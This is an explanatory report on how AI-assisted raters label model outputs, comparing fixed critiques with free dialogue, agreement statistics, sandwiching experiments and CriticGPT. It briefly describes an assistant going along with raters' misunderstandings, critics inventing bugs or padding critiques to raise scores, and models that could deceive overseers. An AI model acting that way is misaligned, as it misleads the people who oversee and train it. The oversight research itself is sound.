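# Labels from rater–AI dialogue and labels from fixed critiques: reproducibility and auditability

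## How labels are made from a fixed critique and from a dialogue

Companies that train AI models pay people, called raters, to grade the models' outputs. Each grade is recorded as a label, which may be a score, a preference between two answers, or a plain "correct" or "incorrect". Many outputs are too long or too technical for a rater to check alone, so raters often get help from an AI assistant, which may or may not be the model whose work they are grading. In some projects, the rater reads a fixed critique, an assessment that a model wrote once and that every rater sees unchanged. In others, the rater talks with the assistant and asks about whatever seems doubtful. The choice of method can change the label an output receives, and the labels are then used to train a model.

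### From a label to a trained model

The standard way to train on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a piece of text and returns a single number for how good it is. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

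The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. Training adjusts the scores so that the probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. This step preserves very little of a rater's reasoning. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a binary signal for the reward model. A label made after a twenty-minute conversation and one made after a glance at a critique would both reach such a reward model as one bit.

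AI models now produce much of the feedback that people used to give. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

Those are also the tasks that people find hardest to grade. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked online raters whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Raters who did their own research online were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, which is a reason to combine the two rather than simply replace the raters. Code is also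 hard to grade. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI critics found errors in training data that had been accepted as flawless.

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on work that people struggle to evaluate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, write that most proposed solutions assume help for evaluators is easier to judge than the original work. Their example is a bug in a program, which may take an hour to find but a minute to confirm once someone has pointed to the line. However, Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, described raters who did worse with a mistaken assistant than they would have alone, and others who ignored an assistant that was right.

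### One code answer, graded both ways

In an invented example, a shopkeeper asks a model for a Python function that takes a list of the day's sales and returns the average sale, or zero if there were no sales. The model's function divides the sum of the list by its length. This works when there are sales, but on a day without any, the length is zero and dividing by it stops the program with an error, so the right label is "incorrect".

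With a fixed critique, the rater opens the item and sees a 150-word critique beside it. Most of it discusses the code's clear variable names and its correct result for a list such as 10, 20, 30. One sentence near the end mentions the empty list and the request for zero. The rater reads it, sees that the code has no line for that case, and enters "incorrect". Another rater who opens the item a month later sees the same text, though they may still choose a different label, perhaps because they skim past that sentence or decide that a day without sales hardly matters.

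Now suppose two raters label the item and may question an assistant. The first has written software and asks which inputs could make the function fail. The assistant names the empty list, and the rater asks what would happen then. After these two questions, the rater enters "incorrect". The second rater asks whether the formula for the average is right, whether refunds entered as negative numbers would cause problems, and whether a long list would slow the program down. Satisfied with the answers, the rater enters "correct". Everyone was honest and the assistant made no mistakes, but the labels differ because only the first rater asked about the empty list.

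The assistant can also add variation, because a language model that samples its words may reply differently when asked the same question again. A session is one conversation between a rater and the assistant about one item, from the opening question to the label.

| | Fixed critique | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater saw | One stored text, identical for everyone | A separate transcript for every session |
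| What the rater did | The label, and perhaps the time spent | The questions, their order, the stopping point and the label |
| What a repeat requires | The item and the stored text | The item, the same assistant with the same settings, and a rater who asks the same things |
| What usually goes unrecorded | Whether the rater read closely, and which sentence decided the matter | Which reply decided the matter, and any checks made outside the chat |

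### Reproducibility and auditability

Reproducibility is how often an item gets the same label when another rater, or the same rater at a later time, repeats the procedure. Researchers mostly measure agreement between raters. *Consistency is Key* (2023) points out that studies rarely if ever report whether raters agree with their own earlier labels, although that agreement directly shows whether a label is stable over time.

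Auditability is how well someone who was not present can tell from the record why a rater gave a label and whether the label was justified. Outsiders can seldom do this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it, and that there are only limited tools for checking whether a finished model matches the instructions given to its annotators.

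A procedure can be reproducible or auditable without being both. Suppose the stored critique of the sales function consisted only of the words "reject this answer." Nearly every rater might reject the function, making the label highly reproducible, but an auditor could not learn from the record what anyone thought was wrong with it. The two conversations produced conflicting labels, but an auditor with both transcripts can see that one rater asked about failing inputs and the other never did. The auditor can then run the function on an empty list and determine which label to keep.

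Neither reproducibility nor auditability makes a label true. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compares raters to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and agree completely but both be wrong.

### Putting a number on agreement

The plain percentage of items on which two raters agree flatters them, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

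kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The counts below come from a worked example by Artstein and Poesio, with their two categories renamed to suit code answers. Two raters each labelled the same 100 items.

| | Rater A: correct | Rater A: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: correct | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: incorrect | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

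The raters agree on 20 + 50 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. Rater A labels 30% of items "correct" and rater B labels 40% "correct". If they chose independently, without regard to the items, they would agree on "correct" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the items and on "incorrect" for 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, a total of 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance is largest when one label dominates. Two raters who each approve 95% of answers would agree on 90.5% of them by chance alone.

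In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) explains that Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing labels, and to scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. James also explains that the intraclass correlation, which is designed for numerical scores, measures the share of variation that comes from real differences between items.

These statistics can give different impressions of the same set of labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single annotator's grade on a five-step scale was 0.571, below the usual threshold for reliable data. The intraclass correlation for the average grade of a whole panel was 0.802, which counts as good. The first figure is the relevant one for a developer who buys one label per item. When the annotators picked winners between answers, pairs of them agreed 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss's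 kappa, which allows for more than two raters, was 0.421. For one yes-or-no question that got a "yes" in only 11.8% of cases, kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.846. Kappas for fixed critiques and for dialogues are therefore comparable only when the two sets of labels contain a similar mix of verdicts.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that do not

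Random errors are label mistakes that differ between raters and sessions, so averaging several labels reduces them. Systematic errors recur in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them, and a model can learn them. The second rater's oversight in the sales example is random to the extent that other raters would have asked different questions. If the stored critique had left out the empty list, almost everyone relying on it would have entered "correct", and a hundred more labels would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Dialogue can also produce systematic error, for instance if the assistant wrongly assures every rater that the function handles empty lists, or if hardly any raters think to ask about them.

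Real labels contain both random and shared errors. When Jain and colleagues replaced individual ratings with a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%, so some of the error was random. But if five raters each had an independent 75% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many mistakes fell on the same sentences. In a later experiment, they also found a shared cause of error. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning together with its verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences where its overall verdict was wrong.

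For training, whether labeling mistakes are random or systematic matters more than the kappa score. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed why with a simulation that generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappa, and its predictions matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its test scores then overstated its real performance because the test labels contained the same bias. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, the level that many researchers took as a guarantee of quality.

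Random error still makes a reward model worse at separating preferred answers from rejected ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for a small reward model and 32.6% for a larger one. More labels can make up for some of that loss, but they don't correct a consistent bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) illustrates such a bias with the Bradley–Terry formula. If some condition the raters share moves their choices between two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the favoured answer about 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning can then make the difference more visible in the language model's output.

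### From fixed to free

In free questioning, the rater asks the assistant anything, in any order, and decides when to stop. In scripted questioning, a rule sets the questions, their order or the stopping point in advance. These procedures and the fixed critique lie on a single scale of how much is fixed in advance. If a laboratory fixes the questions, their order and the stopping point, and freezes the assistant so that each question always gets the same reply, the dialogue becomes a fixed critique in question-and-answer form, because every rater reads the same words in the same order.

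A slightly looser arrangement brings variation back. A live assistant's replies may change from session to session even when the questions stay the same, and raters given a menu of six questions will open different ones. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues gave their raters was nearly fixed. Within each version the material was the same for everyone, but drop-down menus let each rater choose how much of it to read.

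A procedure's place on the scale depends on who picks the questions and whether the replies are stored. An experiment that compares a live chat with a stored text changes both at once, so a difference in the labels could be due to either or both. Statisticians can split the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater and the session, but only if several raters label the same items and some of them label those items more than once.

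Supporters of free questioning argue that raters judge best when they can pursue their own doubts, and can cite experiments on chat-assisted question answering. Supporters of the fixed critique, which is now usually written by a model, argue that labels are fit for training only when every rater works from the same text and outsiders can read it too. Supporters of scripted questioning think a good set of rules can ensure that someone always asks about edge cases such as an empty list, whoever the rater is.

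## The case for free questioning

In the sales example, one rater caught the error by asking which inputs could make the function fail. Free questioning lets every rater ask such questions. Whoever writes a fixed critique has to guess what readers will doubt, and the same text has to serve both a programmer and someone who has never written code. In a conversation, a rater can start from whatever confuses them, such as why an empty list has length zero or why dividing by zero stops the program.

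A rater can also test the assistant. If they ask the same question twice in different words and the replies conflict, at least one reply is wrong. They can ask for the line of code or the passage behind a claim and check it themselves. They can also ask about things nobody has mentioned, such as which cases the assistant has not considered. With a fixed critique that praises the variable names but omits the case of an empty list, the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

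### When an answer counts as evidence

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) formalizes this argument mathematically. A powerful language model defends a claim, and a person with limited time and skill asks for details and checks them. In the paper's example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule lists Lee as a keynote speaker from 10:00 to 10:30 and as a panelist from 10:15 to 10:45, the organizer can reject it after comparing those two entries.

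Accepting a claim is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, whatever the model replied. Picking a requirement at random from a complete list and comparing it with the original records meets this standard. The model's explanation of an entry may suggest what to check next, but it does not count as evidence.

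Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q, where q is the highest probability that a false claim would pass. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. Suppose δ is 5% and each check would expose a false claim half the time. The score must then reach 20, and five passed checks bring it to 2⁵ = 32. If the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly, q rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Five passed checks then give a score of 19.9, so the person needs a sixth.

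Questions that follow a hunch may find an error faster than random ones. But the model's replies can influence the hunches, so the guarantee holds only if the rater mixes in random checks at a rate chosen beforehand. The theory therefore supports free questioning more for finding errors than for showing there are none. It also implies that raters need something outside the conversation to check replies against. Zhang and colleagues simulated both roles with language models, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

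### The sandwiching experiment

The main evidence that conversation helps people comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, and the data-labelling company Surge AI supplied the raters. The experiment followed a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model better than any expert, except that experts can still find their mistakes.

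Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting raters talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software from a model but cannot fully specify what they want or check what they get.

The 2022 raters answered multiple-choice questions, so each label was a choice among four options rather than a grade for a model's answer. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology, and QuALITY, which asks about stories and articles of about 5,000 words. Raters had five minutes per QuALITY question, not enough time to read the whole text, but they could search it.

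Ten people took part, five on each test. The researchers left out the top unaided scorer in each group, who got 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other four. Those two knew too much, or read too fast, to stand in for non-experts. The other eight answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful.

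| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Rater with chat | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four raters alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four raters with chat | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Raters who could chat with the assistant beat its best score by about ten points on both tests, so they were doing more than copying its answers. The results also show that chat was better than no help. But nobody in the experiment read a fixed critique, so the results don't show whether chat was better than a well-written one.

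The votes gave more weight to confident raters. With chat, voting added 9.2 points on QuALITY and 2.6 on MMLU. Without chat, it added 1.4 points on QuALITY and 8.8 on MMLU. Voting mainly removes mistakes that differ between raters, so the MMLU figures suggest that raters who used the assistant shared more of their mistakes, perhaps because it gave them the same false information. With four raters and 100 questions, this evidence is weak.

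### How the raters questioned the assistant

Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets per question on MMLU, and 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets on QuALITY, where raters had less time. A reset cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation but left the earlier text on the rater's screen. Resets mattered because the assistant rarely contradicted itself within a conversation and often defended an early mistake.

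One of the published MMLU conversations concerns a deed that limits how a buyer may divide farmland. The rater first described the case without the answer options, and the assistant called the limit a restrictive covenant, which was not an option. After a reset, the rater asked what negative covenants, affirmative covenants and covenants for quiet enjoyment were, and which would cover a limit on lot size. After another reset, the rater pasted in the case with all four options. The assistant chose "negative covenant", the correct answer, both times.

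Several raters asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset after each one. One wrote that resetting between strategies "gave a natural way to cross-examine the assistant's answers." Raters also learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

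A laboratory could write some of these habits down as rules.

| Habit | Possible rule | What still depends on the rater |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions | Ask about every option separately and reset after each | Deciding what conflicting replies mean |
| Requests for quotations | Ask for the passage, then search for it in the source | Judging whether it supports the answer |
| Facts before the verdict | Ask for definitions before asking for an answer | Knowing which terms need defining |
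| Requests for working | Ask for every step | Spotting the faulty step |
| Building on confirmed facts | None that would fit every item | Knowing what has been confirmed |
| Correcting the assistant | None | Noticing the mistake |

Supporters of scripted questioning start with the habits that work well as rules. Even in this experiment, some of the questioning came from the instructions, which suggested resets, requests for quotations, and arguments for and against each option.

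### Confident mistakes

Chat raised the raters' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 points to 12 on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY. This is probably because QuALITY raters could check the assistant's replies against the story, while MMLU raters had no source to consult. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right on only 81% of them.

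One published conversation shows how this could happen. The question was which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 psychology experiment. The rater used true-or-false questions and resets. The assistant rejected both the laissez-faire and the authoritarian style, and the rater chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". The assistant had contradicted itself. It said in one reply that the authoritarian style had moderate results and the laissez-faire style the worst, and in the next that the authoritarian style was the least effective. The rater's method was good for exposing contradictions, but the rater missed this one or did not act on it.

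The assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when the rater was right, but it also went along with the rater's misunderstandings. This makes it risky to ask a question that assumes an unconfirmed fact. One QuALITY rater recommended asking why a character was not at a party instead of whether he was there. That works if the rater has already confirmed his absence, but otherwise the assistant may invent a reason for it.

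Bowman and colleagues list other limits. They revealed the correct answer after every question, so raters could learn which strategies worked. Raters whose labels train a model usually have no answer key. The effect on scores was small: average accuracy rose by 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the assistant had probably seen many like them. The researchers did not train a model on the labels, so they did not test whether labels from conversations make a model better.

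### Did the questioning cause the gain?

The raters credited their questioning strategies, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest another explanation for the MMLU result. They analysed the original transcripts and found that raters sent an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up right and 5.60 when they ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when the rater sent no messages, and lower when they reset the conversation at least once. A replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

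Recchia and colleagues suspect that many raters answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. That strategy could account for much of the gain. If a rater and an assistant were each right 57.2% of the time, made independent mistakes, and the rater deferred only when wrong, the rater would score 0.572 + 0.428 × 0.572, or about 82%. No rater knows so exactly when they are right, but raters could fall short of 82% and still reach the actual score of 75.4%. The strategy stops being useful once the assistant can answer everything the rater can.

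However, the transcripts do not show that asking more questions caused mistakes, because raters probably asked more when a test question was hard. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. Raters there hadn't read the story and so could not already know the answer, which makes QuALITY better evidence for free questioning than MMLU.

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment, described more fully in a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 192 people online and gave them written advice based on the earlier raters' habits. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The assistant, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Raters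 could not use outside sources. Their accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the assistant's direct answers. Raters who had only the chat scored 69%, and those who could also read an argument for each option scored 73%.

Questioning corrected some errors. The assistant's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 items, and raters got 72 of those right. In 40 of those 72 conversations, the rater drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the assistant gave the right answer during the conversation. But raters' overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have got about 100 items wrong where the direct answer was right. Recchia and colleagues also point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

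### Studies with newer assistants

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested chat on a much larger scale, with 396 MMLU questions and two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In one version of the experiment, people answered alone and then again after a chat. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. That is a large net gain for anyone who gets many answers wrong. On mathematics, though, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone.

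Often the trouble began with how the person asked the question. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer, all about questions GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials when given the full text. GPT-4o gave the correct answer during only 36% of those conversations. In 69% of them, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question, and some people left out information needed to solve it. A laboratory could avoid much of this by automatically giving the assistant the full question, which Bowman's interface did not do.

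People also have less to add when the assistant is better. People chatting with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%. With the weaker Llama model, they were more accurate than the model alone on 44% and less accurate on 39%. Both assistants are now well behind the best models, so the 2022 gain over the assistant alone may not hold with current assistants.

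None of these experiments compares a conversation with a fixed display. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) came closer in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, where they gave people explanations of an AI system's predictions through either a conversation or a dashboard. People who had the conversation understood the system better and trusted it more, but they still relied on it too much, as did people who used the dashboard. Conversations powered by a large language model increased this overreliance.

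*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) describes training two models to build web interfaces, using feedback from several sources. People then compared the results. Models trained on feedback from people who had used the interfaces scored 32 and 49 Elo points above models trained on critiques of the code alone, which on the standard Elo scale means winning about 55% and 57% of comparisons. The confidence intervals overlapped, and the people giving feedback had used a product rather than questioned an assistant. The code critiques also worked best for directly revising individual websites, so the feedback that most improves one piece of work may not be the best for training.

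### Repeating a conversation

Anyone repeating one of these experiments needs the same assistant. Bowman and colleagues give their assistant's size and training method, but not the chat's sampling settings, which control how much replies vary. Recchia and colleagues name a dated version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Chang and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0.7, which allows replies to vary, and they published their conversations.

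The record also has to show every reset. After a reset, the rater can still read the earlier conversation but the assistant cannot, so the same question may get a different answer depending on when the last reset happened. Bowman and colleagues mark the resets in their printed transcripts.

The raters' preparation is harder to reproduce. Raters in the 2022 experiment worked through 100 assisted questions, with feedback after each, and sent the researchers extensive questions and comments. Recchia's raters spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial and about seven minutes on each question. Chang and colleagues did not tell people how to question the assistant. A fixed display removes some of these differences. For example, Jain and colleagues could show separate groups of raters eight different selections from the same stored fact-checks and measure how each selection affected their accuracy.

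A repeat should also report how often raters agree. Every rater in Bowman's experiment labelled every question in their set, so the researchers could have calculated kappa, but they reported only accuracy, confidence and votes. No rater answered the same question twice with the assistant, so the experiment didn't measure how much a label would change if the same person started the conversation again.

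## The case for a fixed critique

A fixed critique makes it easier to find out why a label is wrong. Suppose a rater read the critique of the sales function and approved the function, and a colleague disputes the label. The laboratory can show the same page to five new raters. If four of them enter "incorrect", the first rater probably skimmed past the sentence about the empty list. If all five enter "correct", the problem is probably in the critique, and an editor can move that sentence to the top and test the new version on five more raters. If each rater had a separate conversation with the AI instead, the cause of a disagreement would be much harder to find.

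The text is also short. A rater, or anyone who checks the label later, can read 150 words in about a minute and reread them before deciding. Raters who read the same text may also agree more. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read one AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

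The laboratory can test a fixed critique before any rater sees it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes such a test for critiques meant to train a model rather than to guide raters. The model revises its answer after receiving the critique. The critique passes only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful, since a model can sometimes fix an answer despite vague advice. A critique of the sales function would pass if the revised function handled the empty list and the second check found the critique relevant and useful. The test works only where someone can establish that the revised answer is correct, for example by running the code.

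A laboratory can also give each critique a version number and store that number with every label. If someone finds a false statement in version 2, the laboratory can look up the affected labels and collect them again. In conversations, the same false statement might appear in only one transcript, or in many transcripts in different words.

### Critiques of summaries

In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to write critiques and gave them to raters who were looking for flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberately hidden flaw. For every summary, one rater worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques, ranked by how helpful the model scored them. The assisted rater could adopt a critique with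 a click, edit it, or write a new one.

Assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They might have been accepting whatever the model offered, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had hidden the flaws to check the results.

| | Rater alone | Rater with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
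| Valid flaws per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model's summaries in which the rater found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

With critiques, raters found more real flaws without becoming noticeably less accurate, although they still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The critiques also lowered the ratings of the model's summaries by 0.7 points on average, so a laboratory that mixed assisted and unassisted ratings would be combining two standards.

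The evidence on agreement is weaker. When raters compared two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. If critiques were much easier to judge than the work itself, raters should agree about them more often. The experiment also can't show whether a shared critique makes raters' labels more consistent, because only one assisted rater saw each summary. But Saunders and colleagues published the critiques they showed, the ones raters adopted, and the ratings, so outsiders can see what help each rater had.

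### Flaws that a model detects but leaves out

A critique is useful only if it mentions the flaws that matter. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model both to write critiques and to estimate the probability that an answer contained a flaw. They compared two ways of choosing between two answers. The first was to keep the answer with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. The second was to have the model critique both answers and keep the one whose critique people judged less serious.

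For summaries, choosing answers by the probability gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, so the model could detect some problems that its critiques did not mention. Larger models wrote better critiques but did not close this gap. The pattern was the same for a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

Some of what the model detected may have been something that could not be expressed as a criticism. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognize a writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries often had flaws. A laboratory could still check for this gap before it stores a critique. If the model assigns a high probability of a flaw but the critique mentions nothing serious, the item could go to a second critic. The experiment did not test whether a pointed question would bring out the missing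 flaw, as supporters of free questioning might expect.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors edited code from ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, explained each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

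In one published example, a function should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and the code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. In the same critique, it overstated the importance of several other issues.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had produced itself. The second set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, so it provides little evidence about naturally occurring bugs that people miss.

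An experiment on ordinary training data addressed that question more directly. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, the difference reflects both how well it chose answers to recheck and the effect of reading its critique.

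CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. To reduce this, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors its critiques as drafts to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. Supporters of fixed critiques see this as a major advantage, because an expert can remove a false claim once, before any rater reads it, whereas in a live conversation each rater has to notice it alone.

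The contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was ordinary low-rated code, but agreed more when it contained an inserted bug and they had a description of the bug.

None of these results directly measures whether critiques make labels more accurate. McAleese and colleagues did test this on difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions passed the problem's tests, without running any code. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but generated only one critique for each solution, and they suspect that the critic needed more computing power. They also did not train a model on the assisted labels, and acknowledge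 that a single critique may be much weaker than an interactive procedure.

### Missed flaws and invented ones

A critic that lists more problems will usually catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance without retraining it. Their search procedure made the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, sampled four versions, kept the two with the highest reward-model scores, and continued from those. Four rounds produced 28 candidate critiques. The procedure then chose the one with the highest total:

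total = reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so raters see the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so raters see the long one. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that gave an average of two, three, four or five comments, and mostly used four. They did not know which setting would lead to the best labels, because finding out would have required collecting labels and training a separate model for each setting.

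In the sales example, a critique with two comments might omit the empty-list bug, and raters would approve a faulty function. A critique with five might include the bug but also falsely claim that refunds break the calculation. That claim could lead raters to reject the function even if it handled empty lists correctly. Either setting can produce systematic errors, so the laboratory has to record the setting with each label. Otherwise, if raters approve fewer answers in June than in May, nobody can tell whether the answers got worse or the critic got stricter.

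The setting includes the reviewer's instructions as well as the number of comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that can be instructed to report anything from only certain and critical problems to as many problems as possible. In their account, a comment is worth showing if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out.

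Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers would trust it. For automated checks during training, they prefer to catch as many errors as possible and tolerate false alarms. A person who labels training data needs both few missed flaws and few false alarms, because a missed flaw can teach the model a bad habit and a long list of doubtful claims uses up the rater's time.

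Training also changes the balance between approving wrong answers and rejecting right ones. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a critic that was trained with a reward of 0.8 for correctly identifying a wrong answer and 0.6 for correctly identifying a right one. Its approvals were more reliable than those of a critic trained with equal rewards, but it also rejected more right answers. The record should therefore include the critic's exact version as well as its instructions and length setting. Developers can also impose a word limit during training so that a critic cannot raise its score just by listing more problems.

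### How good newer critics are

Newer models can write critiques that experts rate above those of strong human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned.

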